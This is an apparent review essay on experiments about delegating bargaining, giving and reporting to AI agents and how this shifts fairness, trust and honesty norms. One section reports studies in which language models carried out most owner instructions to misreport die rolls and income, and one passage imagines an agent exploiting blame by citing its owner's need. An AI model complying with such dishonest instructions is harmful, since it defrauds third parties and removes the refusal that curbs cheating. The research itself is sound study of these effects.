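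Formal rules can have a similar effect. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Some groups had no enforcement, while others faced random inspections and fines for anyone caught contributing less than the maximum. Inspections were rare enough that free riding remained profitable. At a 5 per cent chance of inspection, holding back a point led to an average fine of 0.075 points but gained at least 0.5. Contributions still rose from 46 to 83 per cent of the maximum. In a later dictator game with new partners, people from inspected groups gave 32.4 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent for those from the other groups.

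Outside the laboratory, Stagnaro and colleagues found that Americans with more confidence in the police and courts also gave slightly more. The correlation was about 0.08, both among 707 people and in a repeat with 1,705. The 2014 article *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* offers better evidence from a more varied population. In that study, 346 people in Italy and Kosovo played a trust game without enforcement before and after a market game with randomly assigned rules. Trust and trustworthiness rose after the market games with better enforcement.

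Enforcement may also affect other dealings while it is still in place. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical public goods games, with enforcement in only one. Contributions generally rose in the other game as well, by up to 30 to 40 per cent of the effect in the enforced game, according to an earlier version of the paper. Engl and colleagues also found that people became more willing to cooperate, and expected more cooperation, even with strangers.

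None of these experiments lasted more than a few days, and many ended within an hour. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that contributions stayed above the ordinary level for a time after incentives ended, and that the effect persisted more after rewards than after sanctions. But Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which cooperation soon collapsed after groups moved from rules that rewarded it to rules that did not, so a habit formed in 20 minutes may be lost as quickly.

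More importantly, participants in all these experiments kept making decisions themselves. In Peysakhovich and Rand's uncooperative setting, they made dozens, most of them selfish. The results are therefore good evidence that bad practice spreads, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people have no practice at all.

### Willingness to punish

The evidence is mixed on whether punishing carries over as giving does. This matters because the decay models start with people becoming less willing to refuse.

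In Peysakhovich and Rand's second experiment, 122 people could pay to punish selfish behaviour towards someone else. Those from the cooperative setting punished it more. In a public goods game, where selfish behaviour also hurt the punishers, the two groups punished low contributors about equally. The researchers collected minimum acceptable offers in their first experiment but left them out of the main comparison because they did not correlate with people's generosity.

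Stagnaro and colleagues found no clear carry-over from inspections to punishment. Bystanders from inspected groups spent about 28 per cent of their money on punishing someone who had taken everything from another player, compared with about 25 per cent for those from other groups. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 11, so they do not rule out an effect. Among people who had just played the dictator game, those from inspected groups did punish more, perhaps because people who had given generously felt more entitled to punish greed.

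The two experiments differ in who enforced cooperation. Peysakhovich and Rand's players did it themselves, by refusing to cooperate with partners who had defected, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues' players could rely on the inspector. This difference would explain the results if people keep up a habit of punishing only when they do the punishing themselves. Stagnaro and colleagues similarly argue that inspections reward contributing but give nobody a reason to punish. But the experiments also used different games and different kinds of participants, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

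A society that leaves enforcement to a central authority might, on this evidence, stay generous without people becoming any readier to object to unfairness.

### Why the results conflict

Kuwabara's contracts and Stagnaro and colleagues' inspections both produced a great deal of cooperation. Afterwards, people who had used contracts were less trusting than those who never had, while people who had faced inspections were more generous than those who never had. This may be partly because sending money to a stranger is wise only if the stranger is honest, whereas giving a gift doesn't require judging the stranger's honesty. Contracts had given Kuwabara's clients no evidence about whether strangers were honest. This does not explain why trustworthiness also seemed to fall after contracts.

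The experiments also differed in how much room people had to misbehave. An agent who faces a 90 per cent chance of a large fine for misbehaving reveals little by behaving well. In the inspected groups, free riding was still profitable, so a player who contributed showed some goodwill. Ratings leave similar room, because a bad rating costs the seller nothing immediately. People seem most likely to learn to expect good conduct when others behave well but could have misbehaved. Medium enforcement in Bohnet and colleagues' game also left plenty of room, but most second players cheated, so there was little good conduct to learn from.

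The change of setting also matters. Kuwabara's clients faced the same decision as before but without the protection, which drew attention to the risk. The players from inspected groups then played a different game, where habit may have had more influence.

These explanations come from comparing separate experiments, and no single experiment has varied all the conditions. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied both trust and enforcement and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Their explanation is that the same rules can support either good or bad outcomes, depending on what people expect of each other.

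### When the enforcer also does the bargaining

Participants in all of these experiments still made the decisions that the rules applied to, such as how much to entrust, whether to honour a deal or what to contribute. An AI delegate can make those choices too, which weakens the case for expecting good habits to carry over. Kuwabara suggests that people who take moderate risks with strangers come to see themselves as trusting, while Peysakhovich and Rand think that repeated choices turn into habits. Both processes require people to make the choices themselves. Rowan, who bought the folding bike through an agent, has little reason to feel more trusting just because the software took a chance on Celine.

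Owners could still come to expect more honesty from others. An owner whose purchases keep arriving as described may conclude that most sellers are honest, or may credit the agent, as the two companies credited their contract. Owners would also learn less about particular people. Choi and Storr's impersonal traders did not adjust their trust even toward partners who had cheated them, and an owner who reads only a summary of the deal knows even less about the other party than those traders did.

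Ratings would probably keep more of their value if owners continued to write and receive them. Kuwabara's participants either rated service they had bought or were rated on their own conduct. If agents rated each other, a good score would mostly reflect the software's behavior.

Contracts also differ from delegates in that they hold both sides to a price without setting it. In Celine and Rowan's sale, a perfectly enforceable contract could have contained any price that left both better off. A delegate, acting for one side, helps decide which of those prices the two agree on. Experiments on enforcement therefore provide a good deal of evidence about honesty and trust but little about fair division.

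The closest evidence on how people divide gains is a 2013 experiment by Herz and Taubinsky. Peysakhovich and Rand report its finding that people who had traded in highly competitive markets cared much less about fairness in later ultimatum games, and that the effect persisted. Those people had done the trading themselves, but if owners react the same way to bargains their AI agents strike, hard-bargaining agents could change what owners accept from other people, even if the agents are honest and keep their promises.

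## Experiments on what people ask a delegate to do

How hard an AI agent bargains depends partly on what its owner tells it to do. If owners applied the same fairness norms to their instructions as to their own dealings, they would ask an agent to treat others about as well as they would treat them in person. Experimenters can test this by having some people make a choice themselves and others give the same choice to a delegate.

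People who delegate to another person often act more selfishly. With AI delegates, people were more cooperative in some experiments and much less honest in others. The difference seems to depend on the kind of choice they delegate and how they give instructions.

### Human delegates and blame

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had some people decide repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People tended to hire the agents who shared least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for one. Hamman and colleagues think the people who hired agents felt less responsible for the result, and the agents felt they were carrying out orders.

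Delegating can also protect people from punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a potential delegate and two receivers, and gave each group 20 points to divide. The dictator could choose a fair division of 5 points each, choose an unfair one that gave 9 each to the dictator and the delegate and 1 to each receiver, or leave the choice to the delegate. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others.

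When a delegate chose the unfair division, receivers punished mainly the delegate and punished the dictator very little. About 40 per cent of delegates chose the unfair division, so a dictator who delegated earned 6.6 points on average before any punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair division. Dictators delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they could not, which suggests that many delegated to avoid punishment. In a version with ten rounds, dictators delegated more often over time, and receivers did not start punishing them more.

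Some dictators could delegate only to a die, which chose the unfair division 40 per cent of the time. Delegating to the die shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the best predictor of punishment was how much each player's move had raised the chance of an unfair outcome. By that standard, an owner who sends out an agent that always bargains ruthlessly should get most of the blame.

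But people do not always apply that standard. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could take money from an intermediary who had $10 to share with a recipient. If the dictator took all $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share and no choice to make. A fourth player, who saw everything, still punished these dictators less than dictators who had kept $10 from the recipient directly.

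A delegate who only announces a decision may protect the decision-maker from blame less than a delegate who makes the decision. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that receivers punished both the spokesperson who announced an unfair decision and the person who had made it. An AI agent that only passes on its owner's price resembles the spokesperson, while an agent that chooses the price resembles Bartling and Fischbacher's delegate.

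### Programming a machine to cooperate

Research had found that people act more selfishly through human intermediaries, and de Melo, Marsella and Gratch expected the same when people acted through AI. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) reports their experiments with 1,225 volunteers, who were less selfish when they acted through AI. Gratch said the result surprised the researchers, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019).

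Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment. Ninety-six Americans played in groups of four and imagined travelling in a car that had come to a stop. Each could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half chose in the moment, and half programmed the car's choice in advance. Over ten rounds, the people who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off more often. This was true among both self-rated selfish and self-rated generous people.

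The proposed explanation is that people who decide in the moment give a lot of weight to the immediate reward, here cool air. When they write a program, that reward stands out less, and they think more about what is good for everyone. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the second experiment supported this explanation. In the third, people could reprogram their cars during the game and still cooperated more, so the effect did not depend on locking them into a decision. They also adjusted their programs to how others behaved, and the effect appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars.

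People may not need a machine to behave more fairly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another study by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. The result was the same when people stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. Henrich and colleagues collected responders' decisions in much the same way in their later cross-cultural work, so their results may be a better guide to how fair people's instructions are than to how people behave while haggling.

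Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran an experiment with a *collective risk dilemma*, in which a group has to raise enough money to avoid a probable loss. Each of the six players had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose it.

Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target. So did 13 of the 15 groups in which each person picked one of five ready-made agents, and seven of the eight in which members set up their own agents. With so few groups, chance could easily account for these differences.

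When people chose among ready-made agents identified only by letters, they picked the most generous one more often, and the one that never contributed less often, than a model based on human play predicted. Of the 48 people who set up their own agent, only four made one that never contributed. About 31 per cent made an agent that always contributed 2, exactly a fair share of the target, and another 41 per cent made agents that contributed more when others contributed less.

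Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device. Once the game has begun, the agent's owner cannot stop contributing out of anger at the other players or fear that they won't contribute their share. This may help groups in which everyone would otherwise wait to see what the others do.

But even a purely selfish owner can have good reason to tell an agent to contribute in this game. Suppose the other five players put in 20 each over the ten rounds. A player who adds the missing 20 keeps 20 for certain, while a player who adds nothing has only a one in ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average.

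Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies in which people designed agents for negotiation or trade and made them more selfish than people usually are when dealing with each other directly. These studies conflict with de Melo's finding of greater fairness, and they are closer to everyday exchange than a game about air conditioning.

### Explicit rules, training data and vague goals

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to cheat if they don't have to spell out how. Each of the 597 participants had ten private die rolls to report, at one cent a point. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

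Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine do it and gave their instructions in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine, with one of three sets of example reports to learn from | about 50% |
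| Machine, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing a rule has to state that a one should be reported as a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. In the bike sale, Celine would have to be fairly brazen to tell her agent to say the latch works. If she only asked for the best possible price, the agent would have to decide what to say about the latch, and she might never find out what it said.

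Some of the drop may come from the dial itself. Only one of its seven settings fully prioritized accuracy, so a participant could fall short of full honesty in many small ways. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, and the dial had a similar effect when its ends were labeled differently.

The researchers had not expected honesty to fall so much when people wrote explicit rules. This result is some evidence against the idea that people behave better when they decide in advance. The rule writers made their choices before a particular roll could tempt them, much as people in the vehicle experiments programmed their cars before they felt the heat. But the rule writers were less honest than people who faced the temptation ten times in a row. Deciding in advance may make people more considerate of a group they belong to without making them more honest.

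Owners usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for both a human and an AI agent. The writers said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for at least some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. Other people who read the instructions thought that 40 per cent did. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in the instructions for the AI agent than in those for the human.

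Another experiment simulated tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35 per cent of the income they declared. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The gap is statistically significant but small.

Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the dice task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the owner's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more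 or less often.

The human agents who refused enforced a norm of honesty at their own expense. An owner whose machine does whatever it is told meets no such refusal. The same request could lead to more cheating when it is made to a machine, and the owner would have less reason to think anyone disapproved.

Owners can also avoid giving instructions. In another of the experiments, people chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and chose completely dishonest machines more often than completely dishonest people. As in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, people could get what they wanted by picking the right delegate.

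### Handing over a moral choice

In the dice experiments, cheating did not take money from another participant. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* used a dictator game, in which every dollar kept is a dollar less for the recipient. People divided $10 and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the session much longer, but about 35 per cent of people chose it, and they gave significantly less money.

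People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a more generous outlook were significantly more likely to do so. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply attracted stingier people. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people find it more uncomfortable to break a norm and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. To separate the effect of sharing responsibility from that of the procedure itself, the researchers gave a control group an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps.

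People sometimes want to hand over a hard choice even when they have nothing to gain from it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect their own pay. Some could leave the choice to an AI, and others could leave it to another participant.

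In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. Earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, but much of it used hypothetical cases or decisions by other people.

Hüholt and Szech think people wanted to avoid the responsibility and persuaded themselves that the AI was capable of making the decision. In the second experiment, some participants knew that no donation would follow. Among people who could delegate to the AI, 29.7 per cent did so when the donation was real and 25.9 per cent when it was hypothetical. This group also rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). People who could delegate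 to a person rated AI the same in both cases.

The difference in ratings is small, and the reasons people gave support a simpler explanation, which is that many may sincerely have trusted the AI. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the proportions were 4 and 44 per cent. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. The researchers had trained it to imitate participants who made the choice themselves.

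People delegated more often when they found the choice difficult. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who found it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. If the same holds in trade, people would be most eager to delegate awkward bargains, such as those with a seller who clearly needs the money. Those bargains probably also give people the most practice in fairness.

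### What people think a delegate should do

None of these choices directly measures what people expect others to approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* The 2,658 participants rated how socially appropriate various actions were, and could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The bonus rewards people for reporting what they think others believe, regardless of their own views.

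In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups considered an even split the most appropriate, and delegating the decision did not change which division people thought was fair.

People nevertheless rated eight of the 11 possible divisions as less appropriate when the language model made them, including every division that favoured its owner. Ratings ran from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.67, and the model's rating was 0.21 lower for giving £4 and 0.20 lower for giving £5.

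The gap at £5 suggests that people objected to more than stinginess, since a model that gave £5 divided the money evenly. Much of the disapproval may be aimed at the owner for delegating the decision at all. That would still be a fairness norm, but it would cover who should decide as well as how much to give.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, they did not judge refusals by a language model less appropriate than refusals by a person. They also thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half from a language model than from a person, perhaps because the model was being unfair to its own owner.

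People would thus have social permission to let an agent enforce fairness for them. This supports the possibility that agents keep offers fair, because in the earlier illustrative model, low offers never become profitable if delegates refuse them often enough. But Niszczota and Antoniou asked people to judge somebody else's delegate. People may approve when another person's agent refuses a low offer and still tell their own to accept any profitable deal, since every refusal costs them money.

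### Why the results differ

Experiments with human delegates show a similar split, so the type of delegate cannot be the whole explanation. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a study by Gawn and Innes, in which people became less generous in a dictator game once they could delegate. They also cite one by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, in which delegation increased contributions to a group project that had to reach a target. Delegates seem to help when people share a goal but struggle to coordinate, and to do harm when one person can gain at another's expense.

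That distinction also fits the experiments with machines. In the vehicle and common-pot games, a group did better if its members cooperated, and players could respond to one another. In the dice task, lying always earned more, and there was no partner to disappoint. But the designs differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from testing honesty rather than cooperation.

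The evidence is stronger for the form of instruction, because Köbis and colleagues assigned it at random and kept everything else much the same. The form of instruction may also help explain the cooperative results. People who programmed a car had to say whether the air conditioning would be on, and people who set up an agent for the common pot had to say how much it would contribute. Neither group could just ask for a good result. If the common-pot players had been able to set a dial to "maximize profit", they might have created agents that contributed much less.

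The chance to shift blame probably also influences what people ask a delegate to do. Bartling and Fischbacher's comparison of a person with a die suggests that people can shift more blame onto a delegate with some discretion than onto a program that does exactly what its owner specified. Language models have a good deal of discretion. But nobody could punish the participants in the dice experiments, so they must have used any excuse the machine gave them mainly to justify their choices to themselves.

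The effect of seeing who loses is harder to determine. Cheating with dice costs only the experimenters money, which might make it feel harmless. In the tax experiment, the loser was the Red Cross, a charity that participants strongly supported, and some still asked their agents to cheat it. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, the recipients were other participants, and they often got almost nothing. Evidently, people do not always treat others well just because they know who will lose. To measure the effect properly, experimenters would have to show the person on the other side to some owners but not to others, while keeping the instructions and the money the same.

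A sale combines all of these elements. Celine and Rowan both gain if they reach a deal, so each has good reason to want an agent that cooperates enough to reach one. But they want different prices, and Celine could profit from not mentioning the latch. The experiments suggest that owners would be fairest if they had to state a price range and say what the agent must disclose, and least fair if they only asked for a good deal. This is an inference from simpler games that didn't involve sales.

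Most participants were also new to delegating, and many did not like it. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues where people tried both delegating a task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves next time. Most of the people who used agents for the common pot said the same. People might feel differently about a tedious chore such as answering messages from buyers. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators delegated more often as they gained experience, apparently because they learned that it was profitable.

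## Experiments on how people treat someone represented by AI

How much an owner gains by delegating depends on how the people on the other side respond, as well as on the owner's instructions. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators profited from delegating because receivers mostly blamed the delegate. Delegating to an AI could instead leave the owner worse off, because people often cooperate less with machines than with each other. Someone who bargains through a machine might face this machine penalty, even though a person receives everything the machine wins.

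In most experiments on the question, people lose something when an AI agent represents them. The loss could come from others' doubt about how the agent will play or from their indifference to the person it plays for. Doubt might fade as people get used to AI agents, but indifference would mean that fairness norms do not fully cover people who delegate.

### ChatGPT decides for another player

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games online. In every game, ChatGPT could make the decision for one of the two players, who still received whatever it earned. In some versions ChatGPT took over at random, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. (Another 647 people took part only as judges of who had made a decision, which brings the total to 3,552.)

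In the *stag hunt*, two players earn 8 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. In the *coordination game*, each player picks one of five planets, and they earn 5 each if their picks match and 2 each if they don't. In a simplified version of the trust game, the sender either kept 2 units or sent them, and a receiver who got them had 6 to share or keep.

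When delegation was open, participants stated one decision for a partner who chose in person and another for a partner represented by ChatGPT:

| Decision | Partner decides in person | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who trusted the receiver | 74% | 62% |
| Amount receivers returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
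| Players who picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Minimum acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reported trust in human partners at 73 per cent and cooperation with them in the prisoner's dilemma at 57 per cent. Its other averages for these two games, and its averages for ultimatum offers, match those in the later version. It also estimated that two people who treated each other as they treated ChatGPT would earn about 6 per cent less than two who treated each other as people.

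The last row of the table, on willingness to refuse, matters most for the models of how norms decay. Participants did not accept worse offers from ChatGPT than from a person. If anything, they demanded slightly more from ChatGPT, though the difference of 0.05 out of 10 is too small to matter much in practice.

Participants were about as generous to people who had chosen to delegate as to people whose decisions ChatGPT had taken over at random, so they did not clearly punish the choice to delegate. However, the gap in treatment between partners who decided in person and those represented by ChatGPT was about twice as wide when delegation was a choice, partly because participants treated people who had kept the decision a little better. Dvorak and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, so it may be due to chance, but it could also mean that people get some credit for dealing in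 person.

Some participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT imitated someone with those preferences. Their partners knew this but treated them no better. Partners rated how well the AI's decisions matched the other person's at an average of 1.94 out of 4, compared with 1.54 without the questions. People who give an agent careful instructions may therefore be treated little better unless the other side believes that the agent follows them.

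### Doubt about the machine, or less concern for its owner

The stag hunt helps separate these two explanations. A player who expects the other to cooperate earns 8 by cooperating and only 5 by defecting, so exploiting a cooperative partner gains them nothing. People who cooperated less often when ChatGPT was deciding must mostly have doubted that it would cooperate. The same reasoning applies to the coordination game, in which both players want to make the same choice.

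Doubt cannot explain why receivers in the trust game returned less, because ChatGPT had already trusted them by the time they decided and they faced no further risk. Their decisions left the person it represented with about 8 per cent less. In a survey, participants also said they cared less about equality when AI made the other person's decision (an average rating of 2.99 out of 4) than when that person decided themselves (3.26). Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

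Some of the doubt about ChatGPT was misplaced, because it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt and made more generous ultimatum offers than people did. It also accepted lower offers than they did, so proposers who offered it less guessed sensibly. Senders in the trust game were right to be wary, because ChatGPT returned little of what they sent.

Participants got no feedback between games, so they could not learn any of this. Those who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like the others. But the experiment used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, when few people had dealt with an AI agent acting for someone else, so it provides little evidence of how people would react after years of doing so.

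### A label with no machine behind it

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) told 2,234 people in the United States that some players in their groups might be AI, although people made every decision. Each player saw a "Human" or "AI" label on the other two members of the group but did not know their own label. Any difference in earnings between players labeled "Human" and players labeled "AI" therefore had to start with how others reacted to the label.

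The three players had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at first, but its value fell steadily to zero, which gave everyone a reason to settle quickly. The same three people played ten rounds together, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence human-labelled players earned. An owner would need an agent that bargained about 21 per cent better than a person to make up for a penalty of that size.

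The disadvantage began with the opening offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". AI-labelled players did not know that others saw them as machines, so it is unsurprising that they discriminated in the same way, though somewhat less. The gap in opening offers averaged about 0.8 points when a player faced both labels at once and 0.5 when both opponents had the same label, so seeing a person and a machine side by side may increase the penalty. This could also have happened in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, where participants stated their two decisions together.

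AI-labelled players were a little less likely to be part of the final agreement (83.5 per cent of rounds against 88.2), but this explained only about 29 per cent of the earnings gap. The rest came from smaller shares in the deals they joined. Even when all three players agreed to the division, AI-labelled players earned about 12 pence less. They probably settled for less because human-labelled players more often ended up in two-player deals with each other, which made holding out riskier for AI-labelled players. A platform that checked only whether people with AI delegates could find trading partners would miss most of the disadvantage.

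The penalty was nearly twice as large for a single "AI" grouped with two "humans" as in groups with two "AIs" and one "human". If real markets work the same way, the penalty will be largest for the first people to delegate and will shrink as delegation spreads.

Half the groups heard that the AI players were independent agents. The others heard that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second, so there was little sign that mentioning a person behind the AI narrowed it. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, since the data are compatible with delegation cutting the gap by about 8 pence (roughly half) or widening it by about 7.

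This experiment isolates people's reaction to the label, but it cannot show what owners would earn overall, because a real agent would bargain differently from a person. About 9 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI.

### When a person gets the money

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found that people treated an AI differently when its earnings could reach a person. They had 78 students in Osaka bargain over 100 points. If a responder refused the first offer, the two swapped roles, but the delay reduced the value of each point to 60 per cent for the original proposer and 40 per cent for the original responder. A second refusal led to a third and final offer, with points worth still less.

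A third of the students bargained with each other. Another third bargained with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's payment. The rest bargained with the same agent, but its points could go to another participant. Each student in this group had an even chance of being paid based on what an agent had earned against someone else.

| Other side | Students' average opening offer | Offers below 50 that students accepted |
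|---|---|---|
| Another student | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a participant | 38.3 | 97.6% |

The possibility that a person would benefit did not make proposers more generous, but it made responders much less likely to refuse. The agent nearly always opened with an offer of 40. A responder who refused it would have needed all 100 points in the next stage to break even, so refusing was a form of costly punishment. Most of that punishment disappeared when a participant might bear the cost. The money at stake does not explain the change, because the payment rule halved the chance that a student's own bargain would count, which reduced the expected loss from refusing.

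Students were more willing to accept unequal offers from this agent than from each other. This benefited the participant who might receive the agent's money, but it also meant that unequal offers met less resistance. Students probably responded this way because rejecting a person's stingy offer punishes the person who made it, whereas rejecting the agent's offer took money from a participant who had no part in the decision.

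Real owners are more responsible for the offers, since they choose the agent and tell it how to bargain. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT represented the player who gained from an unfair offer, and minimum acceptable offers did not fall. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that people might be more reluctant to punish an owner they see as a bystander than one they hold responsible. An agent could exploit this by mentioning its owner's need for money but not the owner's instructions.

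Fu and colleagues' result also needs more evidence. Each group had only 26 students, and the simplest comparison counts several decisions by the same student as if they came from different people. The experimenters never told students outright that the agent's points could go to somebody else. Students had to work this out from how their own payment might depend on an agent, and some proposers may not have done so. However, Fu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ozkes and colleagues (2024), whose participants were more willing to give up money in an ultimatum game when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

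People can also exploit a machine while knowing that it plays for someone. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with other people and with artificial agents acting for a person. In one-off games, people cooperated equally often with both. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the agents, even though a person stood to lose. They were also more likely to defect while expecting the agent to cooperate, which doubt about the machine does not easily explain. The experiment compared people with their delegates, so it does not show whether people would have cooperated even less with agents that represented nobody.

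Of these experiments, only Fu and colleagues' kept the AI the same and changed whether its money could reach a person. Godazgar and colleagues changed only the description of the AI, and players may have given little thought to who would be paid. Both results could hold if a human beneficiary makes people reluctant to refuse a deal but doesn't make them want to offer more. Refusing can take away everything the other person would have received, while offering 38 points instead of 42 takes away only 4.

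### Fair agents and anonymous groups

An AI agent's behavior can also affect the penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and everyone knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers designed selfish AI agents to look after themselves, cooperative agents to try to help the other player, and fair agents to balance both interests with a slight preference for their own.

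People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated much less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative ones, even though cooperative agents always kept their promises. Among those who met cooperative agents, some thought that most people would return the kindness, while others expected people to take advantage of it. Those who met fair agents expected more cooperation from other participants than even people in the all-human games did.

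These expectations predicted cooperation better than anything else in the survey, including how trustworthy the partner seemed. This suggests that people can form a norm of cooperating with a machine if it does not seem easy to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. But these agents differed from the rest in how they wrote and reasoned, so the finding does not show that agents should sometimes break promises. People generally broke promises to agents more often than promises to other people, which suggests that they still treated agents somewhat worse even where overall cooperation was no lower.

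The agents in this experiment did not represent anyone, so the results apply only indirectly to delegates. An owner who wants to seem nice might do better with an agent that expects something in return than with one that agrees to everything. But good behaviour may not secure an equal share. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, the players labelled as AI were people and behaved like people, yet the gap in their earnings showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds. Both players can gain from cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in Godazgar and colleagues' game every extra point for one player came out of someone else's share. Their players also could not talk to each other.

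In larger groups, people may not react to an AI member at all. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play public goods games in groups of three people and a simple program. They labelled the program as human in some groups and as AI in others. Each player had 100 tokens a round and learned only the group's total contribution. Average contributions in the two kinds of group differed by less than half a token, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Participants in both kinds of group also gave similar answers about how much people ought to contribute.

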